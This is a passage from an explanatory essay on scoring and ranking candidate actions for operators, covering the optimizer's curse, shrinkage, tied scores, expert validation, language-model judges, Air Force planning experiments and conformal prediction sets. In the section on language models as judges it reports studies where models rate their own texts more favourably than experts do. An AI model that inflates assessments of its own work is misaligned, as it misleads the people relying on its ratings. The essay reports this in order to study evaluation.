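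Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. For equally good actions, Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, writes the expected excess as

σ × m_N,

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m_N is the average highest value among N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For N = 5, m_N is about 1.16, and for N = 30 it is about 2.04. Arbuzov uses the same law to explain why the winners of auctions tend to overpay, and part of why "best-of-n" sampling disappoints, when an AI model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

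N is the number of actions the system scored, which may be far more than the operator sees. If the system searches a million layouts and shows the operator five, N is a million. With independent errors of 10 points and equal true values, the top layout's score would be about 49 points too high. The excess should be smaller in real searches, because similar layouts share much of their error, which raises or lowers their scores together. But it still tends to grow with the size of the search, so a larger search can give the operator a better action with a less believable score.

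The problem also shrinks when the actions differ in true value. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The table below converts these figures to scores with an error of 10 points.

| Gap between one true value and the next | Average excess of the top score | Chance that the top-scored option is the best |
|---|---|---|
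| 0 points | 8.5 points | 33% |
| 4 points | 7.8 points | 50% |
| 10 points | 5.4 points | 73% |
| 20 points | 2.1 points | 92% |
| 30 points | 0.7 points | 98% |

The correction fixed a simulation error that had made the curse look milder. For a gap of 10 points, the 2006 paper had reported an excess of 2.2 points instead of 5.4.

An inflated score and a wrong choice are different problems. Suppose A scores 80 but has a true value of 65, while the best action, B, has a true value of 70. An operator who picks A gets 15 points less than its score, but loses only 5 by not picking B. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call this loss of 5 the regret. If the operator must pick from the list, only the regret matters. The inflation matters when the operator compares A with something outside the ranking, such as paying a power station to reduce its output. The effect of that payment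 may be well known, but the operator could skip it because A's score is inflated.

### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a *prior*, an estimate of how good such actions usually are, and to rank the actions by the result. Because this pulls extreme scores towards the usual value, statisticians call it *shrinkage*. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and a score x has an error with standard deviation e, then with normal distributions

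corrected score = m + s² / (s² + e²) × (x − m).

Suppose similar actions have averaged 60 in the past, with a spread of 10. Action A scores 80 with an error of 15, because its effect depends heavily on the wind forecast. The fraction in the formula is 100/325, or about 0.31, so A keeps 31% of its 20-point lead over the average and falls to about 66. Action B scores 77 with an error of 5. Its fraction is 100/125, or 0.8, so it falls to about 74. B now ranks first, and under these assumptions it has about a 78% chance of being the better action.

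The order flips because the errors differ. If both errors were 15, A and B would each keep 31% of their distance from 60, and A would stay ahead. When every action has the same prior and the same error, shrinkage makes the scores more realistic but never changes the ranking.

A reader's comment under the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with unequal errors. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each has a label estimating the number. The first label is exact and reads 50. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Five of those labels read above 50, and the highest reads 60, so someone who trusts the labels would pick a box with 45 coins over the one with 50. Denrell and Liu (2012), cited in a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, showed that when reliability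 varies enough between options, the option with the highest score can be a predictably wrong choice.

Critics of the method are right that it depends on having a reasonable prior. In the example, B ranks first only if the prior mean is below about 75, so a designer who believed that such actions usually score 80 would rank A first again. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so when someone has selected the winners. They adjust the amount of shrinkage for each experiment to limit the effect of a poor prior. Another approach is a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior from the whole group of scores. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper from 2007, both that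 paper and Smith and Winkler's used one.

The designer also has to know how large each error is, and repeated scoring can make errors look smaller than they are. For example, twelve language models with similar training may give an action nearly the same rating. Arbuzov calculates that if their biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them removes bias about as well as averaging 1.1 independent judges. A designer who took their agreement as a sign of small error would shrink the score too little. For a power grid, a better method is to replay past days with the actual weather and compare the results with the earlier scores. Viebahn and colleagues list this kind of check, against real-time data, among the improvements they want for GridOptions.

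Shrinkage is not always worth using. Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulated experiments and found none that was best for every purpose. When the options differed greatly, the uncorrected score gave the least biased estimate. When they were similar, it was better to use separate data to choose the winner and to estimate its value. To minimise regret, they recommend picking the option with the highest raw score. This is consistent with the example of A and B, because outcomes in their basic model vary equally under every option, and shrinkage tends not to change the order when errors are equal.

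A grid tool could use separate data by choosing its shortlist with one set of forecasts and displaying scores from another. GridOptions does something similar when it recalculates its shortlist with the AC model. This step reveals plans that looked good only because of the DC approximation. But both models use the same forecast, so a plan that was shortlisted because of a favorable error in the wind forecast will still look good.

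### When two actions cannot be told apart

In the original list of five, A leads B 80 to 77. If both scores have independent errors of 10 points, the difference between them has an error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. Taken at face value, the scores give A only a 58% chance of being better. Showing A as number 1 and B as number 2 on a screen makes A's lead look much more certain than that.

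The usual fix is to draw an error bar around each score, but error bars can make the comparison look more uncertain than it is. A and B normally depend on the same forecast, so if less wind than expected helps one, it probably helps the other too. If the correlation between their errors is 0.95, the error of the difference is only about 3 points, and A's chance of being better rises to 83%. The error bars don't change, and they still overlap almost completely. The system should therefore compare the actions directly. It can simulate both under the same 100 forecasts and report how often A did better, such as 58 times or 83 times.

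If the comparison between A and B is close, it is more honest to show them as tied than to rank them. Designers then need a rule for which actions belong in the tied group. Suppose they treat any gap of less than five points as a tie. A at 80 ties with B at 77, and B ties with C at 74, but A and C are six points apart and so do not tie. Comparing every action only with the top one avoids this contradiction and puts just A and B in the group. Designers can also show a range of ranks, such as "1st to 3rd". Berman and colleagues cite statistical tests by Mogstad and colleagues (2024) for this.

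The cut-off should reflect the real uncertainty in the scores. Groeneveld and colleagues round line loads to a tenth of a percentage point before comparing plans, so that numerical noise doesn't create false differences. That precision is sensible inside an algorithm, but the error in a day-ahead wind forecast is likely to be much larger, so a display for operators should round more coarsely.

Within a tied group, the operator needs to see how the actions differ. Actions A and B may have almost the same total score because A relieves more of the overload and B is easier to switch. The separate ratings are then more useful than the sum. The display should also show the substations involved and the worst result across the forecasts. When layouts stay safe equally long, GridOptions breaks the tie by line load or by the number of open couplers. An operator could likewise break ties by whichever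 criterion matters that day.

Two actions can tie because their scores are nearly equal or because their scores are too uncertain to separate them. If A and B both score between 78 and 82 in nearly every forecast, either will do, and the operator should pick one and move on. If both range from 40 to 100, the forecasts don't show which is better or whether either will work. The screen should make it obvious which kind of tie the operator is facing. When the ranges are wide, the computer should run more simulations of both actions if there is time. If there isn't, the operator has a good reason to prefer the action that is easier to reverse.

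## Checking the scores against expert judgement

To check whether a score of 80 for action A makes sense, a designer can ask people who run power grids to rate the same action. *Expert judgement*, meaning ratings, rankings or choices by qualified people, is the usual standard for checking scores, mostly because many fields have nothing better. But experts disagree with one another, often more than outsiders expect, so the designer also has to measure how much they disagree.

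### Running the check

The designer should start by choosing a sample of cases, say 100 past overloads, before seeing how well the system did on them. Rare emergencies should make up a larger share of the sample than they do in practice, because a wrong score does the most harm in them. For each overload, the experts should rate the actions the system proposed and also a few that it scored poorly. If every action is good, the experts will give them all similar ratings, leaving almost no ranking to compare with the system's.

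Several experts then rate all the actions independently. They need the information an operator would have, but they should not see the scores, because someone who has just read "80" is likely to give a rating near 80. It is also best to hide who or what proposed each action and to shuffle the actions differently for each expert, so that neither the source nor the order influences the ratings. The scale also needs fixed points, for example 0 for an action that makes the overload worse and 100 for one that clears it with no further work.

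The designer should compare the experts with each other before comparing any of them with the system. If two experienced operators often disagree about the best of five actions, a system that disagrees with one of them just as often may be doing fine.

An expert who rates five actions for each of 100 overloads must give 500 ratings, which takes more than eight hours at a minute each. This workload is probably why so many published studies have few experts or few cases.

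### Level, order and the top action

Suppose two experts, Ines and Karl, rate the five switching actions from the original example.

| Action | System's score | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 58 | 82 |
| B | 77 | 62 | 74 |
| C | 74 | 55 | 78 |
| D | 56 | 35 | 44 |
| E | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Average | 65.4 | 46.0 | 65.6 |

Statisticians often measure agreement in order with Spearman's correlation, ρ. If d is the difference between an action's two ranks and n is the number of actions, then without ties

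ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, and reversed rankings give −1. Ines swaps the system's first two actions. A and B are each one rank off, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Karl keeps A first but swaps B with C and D with E. Four actions are each one rank off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

By this measure the system agrees more with Ines than with Karl, even though Karl would have chosen A, the system's top-rated action, and Ines would have chosen B. For an operator who takes only one action, the agreement with Karl matters more. Kendall's τ has the same weakness, since it is also higher for Ines (0.8) than for Karl (0.6).

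A designer should therefore also count how often the system's top action matches the expert's. This count is a little crude because it doesn't distinguish a slightly worse choice from a much worse one. Ines rates A, the system's choice, only four points below B, so the loss by her ratings is four points. The average loss over many cases is probably the most useful single number for a list of actions.

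The ratings also differ in level. If Ines is right, the system's order is nearly correct but its 80 is really a 58, which matters to an operator who is deciding whether to switch at all or to pay a power station instead. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation ignores such a shift and comes to 0.99 for Ines. Lin's concordance correlation penalises it:

ρ_c = 2 × covariance / (variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)²),

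where the covariance measures how far the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The result is 0.56 for Ines and 0.88 for Karl.

Agreement on one list is weak evidence, because someone who ranked five actions at random would match the system's top choice one time in five and reach a ρ of 0.9 or more in 5 of the 120 possible orders. With many lists, the designer should calculate ρ for each list and then average. Pooling all the ratings into one correlation can be very misleading. If the system and the experts both give about 80 to every action in mild overloads and about 40 in severe ones, the overall correlation will be high even if they disagree completely about which action to take.

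Some experts answer only yes or no to a question such as whether a plan would work. Two people who each approve 90% of plans at random will agree on 82% of them (81% where both approve and 1% where both refuse). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two agree on 91% of plans, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

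### Language models as judges

Most recent studies check ratings by language models, usually of texts or ideas rather than actions that an operator could carry out. The results still show that agreement with experts can differ depending on whether the comparison is of the level of the scores, their order or the top choice.

In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model write advice for rice farmers in Fukushima, Japan, and then revise it ten times, with new data analysis each time. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models rated all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, such as clarity and practicality. Each rater got the versions in random order and did not know which revision was which.

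The language models' scores were far too high, averaging between 1.4 and 2.3 points above the crop scientists' on every criterion. The two groups agreed much better on how the versions ranked, with ρ ranging from 0.58 for clarity to 0.90 for scientific credibility. Overall, the scientists rated the third revision highest, while the models rated the fourth highest. For the overall ratings, ρ was 0.76, but the concordance correlation was only 0.12 because the models' scores were so much higher. With only 11 versions to compare, even the ρ of 0.76 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.94.

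The averages also obscure a disagreement about whether revision improved the advice, which could matter in practice. The scientists rated the tenth revision lower than the original (2.64 against 3.68), but the models rated it higher (5.18 against 4.78). Someone who used the models to pick the best version would have done well, but would have got the wrong answer if they had used them to decide whether the last version was better than the first.

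Models differed a lot in how closely they matched the scientists. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the version each model scored highest with the version the scientists scored highest, on each of seven criteria and on the overall average. Gemini 3.0 Pro's top version was within one revision of the scientists' on seven of these eight measures. Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, came that close on only one. The researchers recommend first testing several models against a small set of expert ratings, and leaving out any from the same family as the model that wrote the text.

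Models can also overrate their own work. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the payment company Visa, five language models each described which kinds of merchant carry a low or high risk of fraud, refunds and disputed payments. All five models and 26 payment experts then rated the five texts, and the experts did not know which model had written which. The models' ratings averaged 0.46 points higher than the experts' on a ten-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 rated their own texts more than a full point higher than the experts did, while GPT-5.1 rated its own almost exactly as they did. Hiding from the models who had written each text reduced the bias in their self-ratings, measured against the other models' ratings, by only about a quarter on average, and the bias never changed direction.

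Language models can also rate lower than experts do. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) had 16 practising managers rate ten AI-written business decisions, each for a different scenario, from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, rated the same decisions lower, averaging 3.53 against the managers' 4.58. Only 57.5% of its ratings were within a point of the managers' average. Subtracting two points from every AI rating, a correction based on the rice study, would have moved the model's average further from the managers'.

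Each scenario had only one decision, so these ratings cannot show whether the model would correctly rank several decisions for the same scenario, as it would need to do for a list of candidate actions.

### Why a panel is easier to agree with than a person

The managers barely agreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.16 between any two of them. The AI judge had a correlation of 0.715 with the average of all 16. Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the judge matches the group's opinion more consistently than the managers match each other. But this comparison favors the judge, because averaging evens out differences between individual managers.

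Each manager's rating combines an opinion that the group shares with that manager's own taste, mood and mistakes. In an average of 16 ratings, the personal parts largely cancel out and mostly the shared part remains. Suppose that any two experts have a correlation of r, that their ratings are equally spread out, and that a judge has an average correlation of q with single experts. The judge's correlation with the average of k experts is then

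q × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)).

With r = 0.158 and 16 managers, the square root is about 2.2. Dividing the judge's 0.715 by 2.2 gives an estimate of roughly 0.33 with a single manager. The same calculation gives the other estimates in this table.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with one manager | Correlation with the managers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Another manager | 0.16 (measured) | 0.34 (average of the other 15) |
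| The AI judge | 0.33 | 0.72 (measured) |
| A perfect measure of the shared opinion | 0.40 | 0.87 |

The judge still did better than a typical manager, but by a factor of about two instead of four and a half. The last row shows that even a perfect score would have a correlation of only 0.40 with a single manager, so a designer who tested it against one expert could easily reject it.

The managers disagreed partly because they rated nearly everything close to the maximum, so small differences in taste decided the order. Experts can agree much better on a question with clearer answers. In the same project, three management academics reached a kappa of 0.73 when they classified a sample of the scenarios and marked the ambiguities in them.

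Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, directly measured the effect of averaging. They had language models score 2,267 British grant applications and compared the results with the original reviewers' scores. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.19 with single reviewers and 0.26 with the reviewers' average, using the same AI scores both times. (With three reviewers per application, the formula predicts 0.27.) Pairs of reviewers had a correlation of 0.24, so the model agreed with a single reviewer slightly less well than another reviewer did. The 0.26 can't fairly be compared with that 0.24, because it measures agreement with an average. Gemma is a small model and was given only two sections of each application, so a stronger model with the full text might do better.

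Members of the funding panels agreed more closely, at 0.38, but they had the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own. Agreement among experts who have read the same opinions is weaker evidence that they are right, because their judgements are not independent.

*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a database for generating AI research ideas, tests a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Three experts rated 72 ideas on six dimensions without knowing which program had produced them. The average correlation between experts was 0.57. Astra's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' ratings, and those of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B had a correlation of 0.43. Liu and colleagues conclude that Astra agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. But if the 0.59 is a correlation with the experts' average rating, it should be compared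 with one expert's correlation with the average of the other two, which would be about 0.64, slightly higher than Astra's.

Nobody carried out any of these ideas, so good agreement doesn't mean they would work. The experts agreed least about soundness, meaning whether an idea's argument holds up, and so did the AI judges. In another test, Liu and colleagues had software write the same ideas in more detail. AI ratings of soundness rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5 for one version of their system, while ratings of the ideas' contribution and importance did not improve. Designers should probably describe all candidate actions at the same length and in the same format when asking for ratings.

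### The Air Force experiments

In its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), the US Air Force has tested software on something closer to a list of candidate actions. Companies build planning tools in a couple of weeks, and military staff work on the same kinds of problem.

In the DASH-2 experiment in the summer of 2025, software and staff chose a weapon for each target. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the software produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, said that not all the AI plans were viable and that the errors were subtle. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor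 proposed for cloudy weather. A hurried commander could easily miss such an error.

Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive and describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It also reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and a person checking all 6,000 at one minute each would need 100 hours.

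DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with longer plans, such as an airstrike with its supporting aircraft or the protection of a drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of people's plans. People typically took around 19 minutes, while the software took less than a minute.

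The 97% is the best system's result, and the public accounts give no figures for the others. The best of several results tends to overstate how good the winning system is, just as the top score in a ranking is usually too high.

The 48% should also be interpreted with care, since experienced planners working on familiar problems would presumably do better. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained some of the reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, gave them an hour and put them under pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the best system had reformatted all of it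 for its software.

Another gap is that the DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The flaw the general described after DASH-2 involved weather, so a good result in DASH-3 does not show that developers have fixed it.

None of these accounts explains who judged whether the plans were viable, what criteria they used, or whether they knew which plans came from software. The accounts also don't report how often two judges agreed or how many plans they examined. A viability rate based on few plans would be imprecise. If the best system made 33 plans and 32 passed, its rate would be 97%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to over 99%. Even a reliable viability rate wouldn't show how well a system ranks plans, because all its plans could be viable and it could still put a mediocre one at the top.

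The Air Force has continued these tests. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a related experiment. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers a later DASH round.

### When experts are the wrong standard

Averaging removes only the mistakes that experts make independently. If every operator at a grid company wrongly learned from the same instructor that a certain switching action is dangerous, a panel of 50 will reject it as firmly as a panel of five, and its members will agree closely. A small example comes from the rice study, where one criterion was whether the advice addressed costs. Both the crop scientists and the language models gave higher ratings on this criterion as the advice was revised. The advice did address costs, but the data contained none, so the model's economic reasoning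 had no basis in the data.

Records of past choices are cheaper than a panel, but they are weaker evidence. A record shows what an operator did but not what the alternatives would have achieved, and the operator may have acted out of habit or because a crew was in the way. If the operator had the AI's list on the screen, the record partly reflects the system's own advice, so checking the system against it would be circular. A system can also depart from the record without doing harm. The neural network that de Jong and colleagues trained often chose differently from its teacher but still kept the simulated grid running on most days.

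Agreement with experts becomes a misleading measure once a system is better than they are. Suppose each of 100 overloads has one right action and the experts find it 70 times. A system that copies the experts agrees with them every time and is right 70 times. A system that is right 90 times must disagree with them at least 20 times, so a designer who chose by agreement would reject the better system. DASH-3 may have had a version of this problem. If the judges were planners like the participants, they were assessing software that produced viable plans twice as often as people like themselves. Still, checking a plan at leisure is usually easier than writing one under pressure.

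Where measured outcomes exist, they are a better test of whether experts and system are right. Wang and colleagues compared the risk levels in their five texts with real payment data from 2021 to 2024. The correlation was 0.77 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.69 for Gemini, 0.61 for Grok, 0.56 for GPT-5.1 and 0.49 for Perplexity Sonar. The 26 experts had also put Claude first, but they had GPT-5.1 a very close second, whereas the data put it fourth. Between the two rankings, ρ is 0.7. The experts were rating clarity and completeness as well as accuracy, so a well-written text could impress them more than its predictions deserved. (Chance may also explain part of the difference, since each model had named only 15 kinds of merchant.)

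Outcomes are also an imperfect standard. A good action can turn out badly because the wind changed, so a designer needs many cases to average out the luck. Thelwall and colleagues make a similar point about research grants, arguing that it would be unfair to mark down a sensible vaccine proposal because the vaccine later had unexpected side effects. Outcomes also usually exist only for the action somebody took. A simulator can replay a past day on a power grid with each of the five switching actions, but a hospital cannot treat the same patient in five ways. An expert panel may therefore be the best standard available for a hospital, and the trial of OrderRex used one.

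Experts are also the right people to ask about questions that measurements can't settle, such as how much extra switching a slightly lower line load is worth, or whether the neighbouring control room could accept the result. For a power grid, it therefore seems sensible to use simulation to test whether action A relieves the line, and to ask experts whether its side effects are acceptable. Experts should give reasons when they object, because "a crew is working there" points to missing data, while "we never do that" may only be habit.

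## Deciding how many actions the operator may choose from

The list of five switching actions could have been any length. A system might show only action A, or the best 50 of a million layouts. A short list may leave out the best action, and a long one leaves the operator with most of the work of choosing.

If the operator has to choose from the list, the chance of getting the best action is

P(the best action is on the list) × P(the operator picks it when it is there).

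A longer list raises the first probability and usually lowers the second. Suppose a designer measured both for three lengths.

| Actions on the list | Best action is on the list | Operator picks it when it is there | Operator gets the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| 20 | 99% | 60% | 59% |

Three is the best of these lengths on average, but not for every overload. When one action is rated far above the rest, the other two are a distraction. A list of three may well miss the best action when ten have similar ratings, so it makes sense to vary the length with the system's confidence.

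### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing the length so that the right answer is on the list at least, say, 90% of the time. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced it in 2005, and roboticists now also use it to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. The usual version is called *split* because the designer keeps some data apart from the data that trained the model. For the power grid, it could work like this:

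1. Take 99 past overloads that the model has never seen, and use a full simulation to find the best action in each.
2. Calculate a *nonconformity score* for each of these best actions, which is high when the model thought the action unlikely to be best. If the model gives every action a share of 100%, the nonconformity score can be 1 minus the share.
3. Sort the 99 nonconformity scores from smallest to largest, and find the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. Here α is the permitted error, n is the number of past cases, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 10% permitted error, the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
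4. In a new overload, list every action whose nonconformity score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The list then includes every action with a share of at least 15%. If the model gives actions A to E shares of 45%, 28%, 18%, 6% and 3%, the operator sees A, B and C. If it gives A 92%, the operator sees only A. The list can also be empty, for example if ten actions have 10% each. The designer needs a rule for that case, such as letting the operator choose freely.

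The best action in the new overload also has a nonconformity score, although nobody knows yet which action it is. If the new overload is the same kind of case as the 99 old ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in one of the first 90 places, where it is no higher than the threshold. The method works even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model produces longer lists.

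The number of past cases limits how small the permitted error can be. With 99 cases and a permitted error of 0.5%, the formula sets the threshold at the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which does not exist. The only safe threshold is then infinite, so the list has to include every action.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The 90% is an average over many overloads, so the chance that the list includes the best action for the overload on the screen may be higher or lower. Suppose 90 of every 100 overloads are routine and 10 happen in storms. A system whose lists include the best action in 98% of the routine cases but only 18% of the storm cases still has 90% coverage. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that some applied papers wrongly describe the method as measuring uncertainty for each individual case. Some variants guarantee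 coverage for each of several groups, such as storm cases, but they need more data.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 past cases that the designer might have collected. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the distribution of the true coverage for one particular set. With 99 cases, the true coverage will be between 83% and 95% in 95% of sets. With 999 cases, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

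The argument about ranks fails if the new case differs from the old ones. It requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the cases, old and new, would not change their joint probability. A new wind farm could break this condition, and so could the list itself if the operators' choices from it change which overloads happen next.

The guarantee also does not cover which action the operator chooses. A list that includes the best action 90% of the time is of little use if the operator then picks another one.

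### Experiments on labelling tasks

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such lists help people. The researchers ran pre-registered randomised trials on three tasks that need no special training: identifying the object in a photograph, the emotion in a Reddit comment, and the type of thing a name refers to in a Wikipedia sentence. In each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers set the permitted error so that both kinds of list would include the right label about equally often. Nobody saw the model's scores or its ranking of the labels.

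The table gives gains in accuracy as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread between people. A *d* of 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large.

| Task | Average labels in a conformal set | Gain of conformal sets over no help | Gain of conformal sets over three labels | Accuracy of the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
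| Emotions | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

In every task, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the fixed list of three labels. In the emotions task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated that task with slightly longer conformal sets, averaging 2.77 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The longer version produced fewer single-label sets, which were the ones people did best with. The lists did not reliably save time, and people were clearly faster with conformal sets than without help only in the names task.

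It is less clear whether the people were needed at all. In the emotions and names tasks, the model alone was more accurate than any of the groups. In the objects task, every group beat the model, including the one without help, although each photograph appeared for only 0.22 seconds. So the conformal sets produced complementarity in one task out of three. Even in that task, the model's lists tended to make people less accurate than they were alone when the objects were ones it recognised badly, such as batteries and blankets.

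### Strict sets against lenient sets

These sets were lenient, meaning participants could choose a label outside them. Participants chose from the conformal sets between 92% and 99% of the time, depending on the task, which was close to the coverage they had been told to expect.

In 2022, Straitouri and colleagues argued for strict sets instead, because a good result with a lenient set depends on the person knowing when to choose an action outside the list. With a strict set, the designer chooses the permitted error and so decides how often the list will mislead the person. However, they tested the idea only on simulated experts.

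Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared the two designs, one strict and one lenient. The strict version offered only the labels in the set, while the lenient version added an "Other" option that opened up the remaining labels. In the experiment, 2,751 people recruited online made 194,407 choices about 1,200 distorted pictures, each belonging to one of 16 categories. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model alone 84.8%. People were more accurate with the strict version than with the lenient one at every competitive setting of the permitted error.

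A strict list can do better because people who are free to leave a list sometimes abandon one that contains the right label. This can outweigh the mistakes that a strict list guarantees when the right label is missing. Suppose a list includes the right label for 950 of 1,000 pictures. With a lenient list, people find the right label for 20 of the other 50. But they also leave the list for 60 of the 950, and are wrong every time. If they had been forced to choose from the list, they might have got 40 of those 60 right. The strict list then loses 20 right answers and gains 40.

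Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez support this explanation with a count. Under the lenient version, people chose the correct label when the list omitted it less often than they chose a wrong label when the list included the correct one. This count is suggestive, but the failures include people who picked a wrong label from the list, which a strict rule would not have prevented. A better test would count only the people who chose a label outside a list that included the correct one, and estimate how many of them would have chosen correctly from the list.

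The study also gives direct evidence that larger sets are harder to use. When the set included the right label, people were more accurate with smaller sets, except on easy pictures.

This pattern helped the researchers find the best permitted error with fewer answers from people. They had 120 calibration pictures, so there were 120 possible thresholds to compare, and trying each one on people would take 120 answers per round. Instead, they assumed that someone who picks the right label from a set of five would also have picked it from any smaller set that still included it. They also assumed that someone who fails with a set containing the right label would have failed with a larger one. From each answer, they could then infer what would have happened under at least half of the thresholds still in question, so one round takes about seven answers. Nobody can test this assumption directly,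 because a person can see a picture for the first time only once. But the method seems to tolerate violations. When the researchers scrambled the recorded answers to break the assumption in every picture, the threshold it found was only 3.8% less accurate than the best one.

### The best list for a particular person

A conformal set always takes actions from the top of the model's ranking, without skipping any. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* that this can be a mistake, because the best set also depends on which options the person confuses.

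Their example has three labels, which could equally be three switching actions. The chance of being the best action is 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C. The operator never confuses B with C, but when either is best, the operator picks A 40% of the time. When A is best, the operator guesses. With all three on a strict list, the operator is right 49% of the time, the most any conformal set can achieve here. The best list contains only B and C, leaving out A even though it is the action most likely to be right. With that list, the operator is right whenever B or C is best, which is 60% of the time.

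De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time, and that even a good approximation cannot be found efficiently in the worst case. They propose a simple method that adds one label at a time, always the one that raises the person's expected accuracy most. On the same kind of distorted pictures, it achieved 92.5% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for the best conformal method. When the pictures were more distorted, the figures were 87.4% and 86.0%. However, the people in this test were simulated, and the method had a perfect description of which labels they confused. A grid company would have to estimate that for its operators and explain to them why the top-rated action was missing.

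Hullman and colleagues raise the more basic problem that nobody has established how a person should use a conformal set. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has disease X with probability 1/2, Y with 1/3 and Z with 1/6. A conformal set with 90% coverage then includes only Y and Z. The doctor could keep 10% for X and divide the rest in the old proportions, giving 60% for Y and 30% for Z. The doctor could also rule out X and consider Y and Z equally likely. A very cautious doctor could ignore the probabilities and choose the treatment whose worst outcome across Y and Z is least bad. If Z is deadly without treatment, the cautious doctor would treat Z, while a doctor using the first method might treat Y after seeing the same set.

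A calibrated probability is easier to use, at least for someone with no information beyond what the model uses, because they can combine it directly with the harm each mistake would do. If the person has extra information, the model's probability may also be wrong from their point of view. The criticism applies less to a list with scores, because the scores show which actions the system rates higher. But it still means that good coverage alone is a weak reason to adopt a list, and a designer has to test what operators do with it.

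### The wildfire study

Labelling a picture is a single decision, but in a control room each switching action changes the situation in which the operator makes the next decision. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested strict sets on such sequential decisions. They recruited 1,600 people online, who each played a wildfire game ten times.

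The game takes place on a map of 100 tiles, some of which are on fire. Every turn, the player puts out one burning tile, while the other fires may spread to neighbouring tiles. A healthy tile shows between one and nine trees, and tiles with more trees catch fire more easily. Fires that the player leaves alone burn out after three turns. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the player's score is the number of tiles still healthy.

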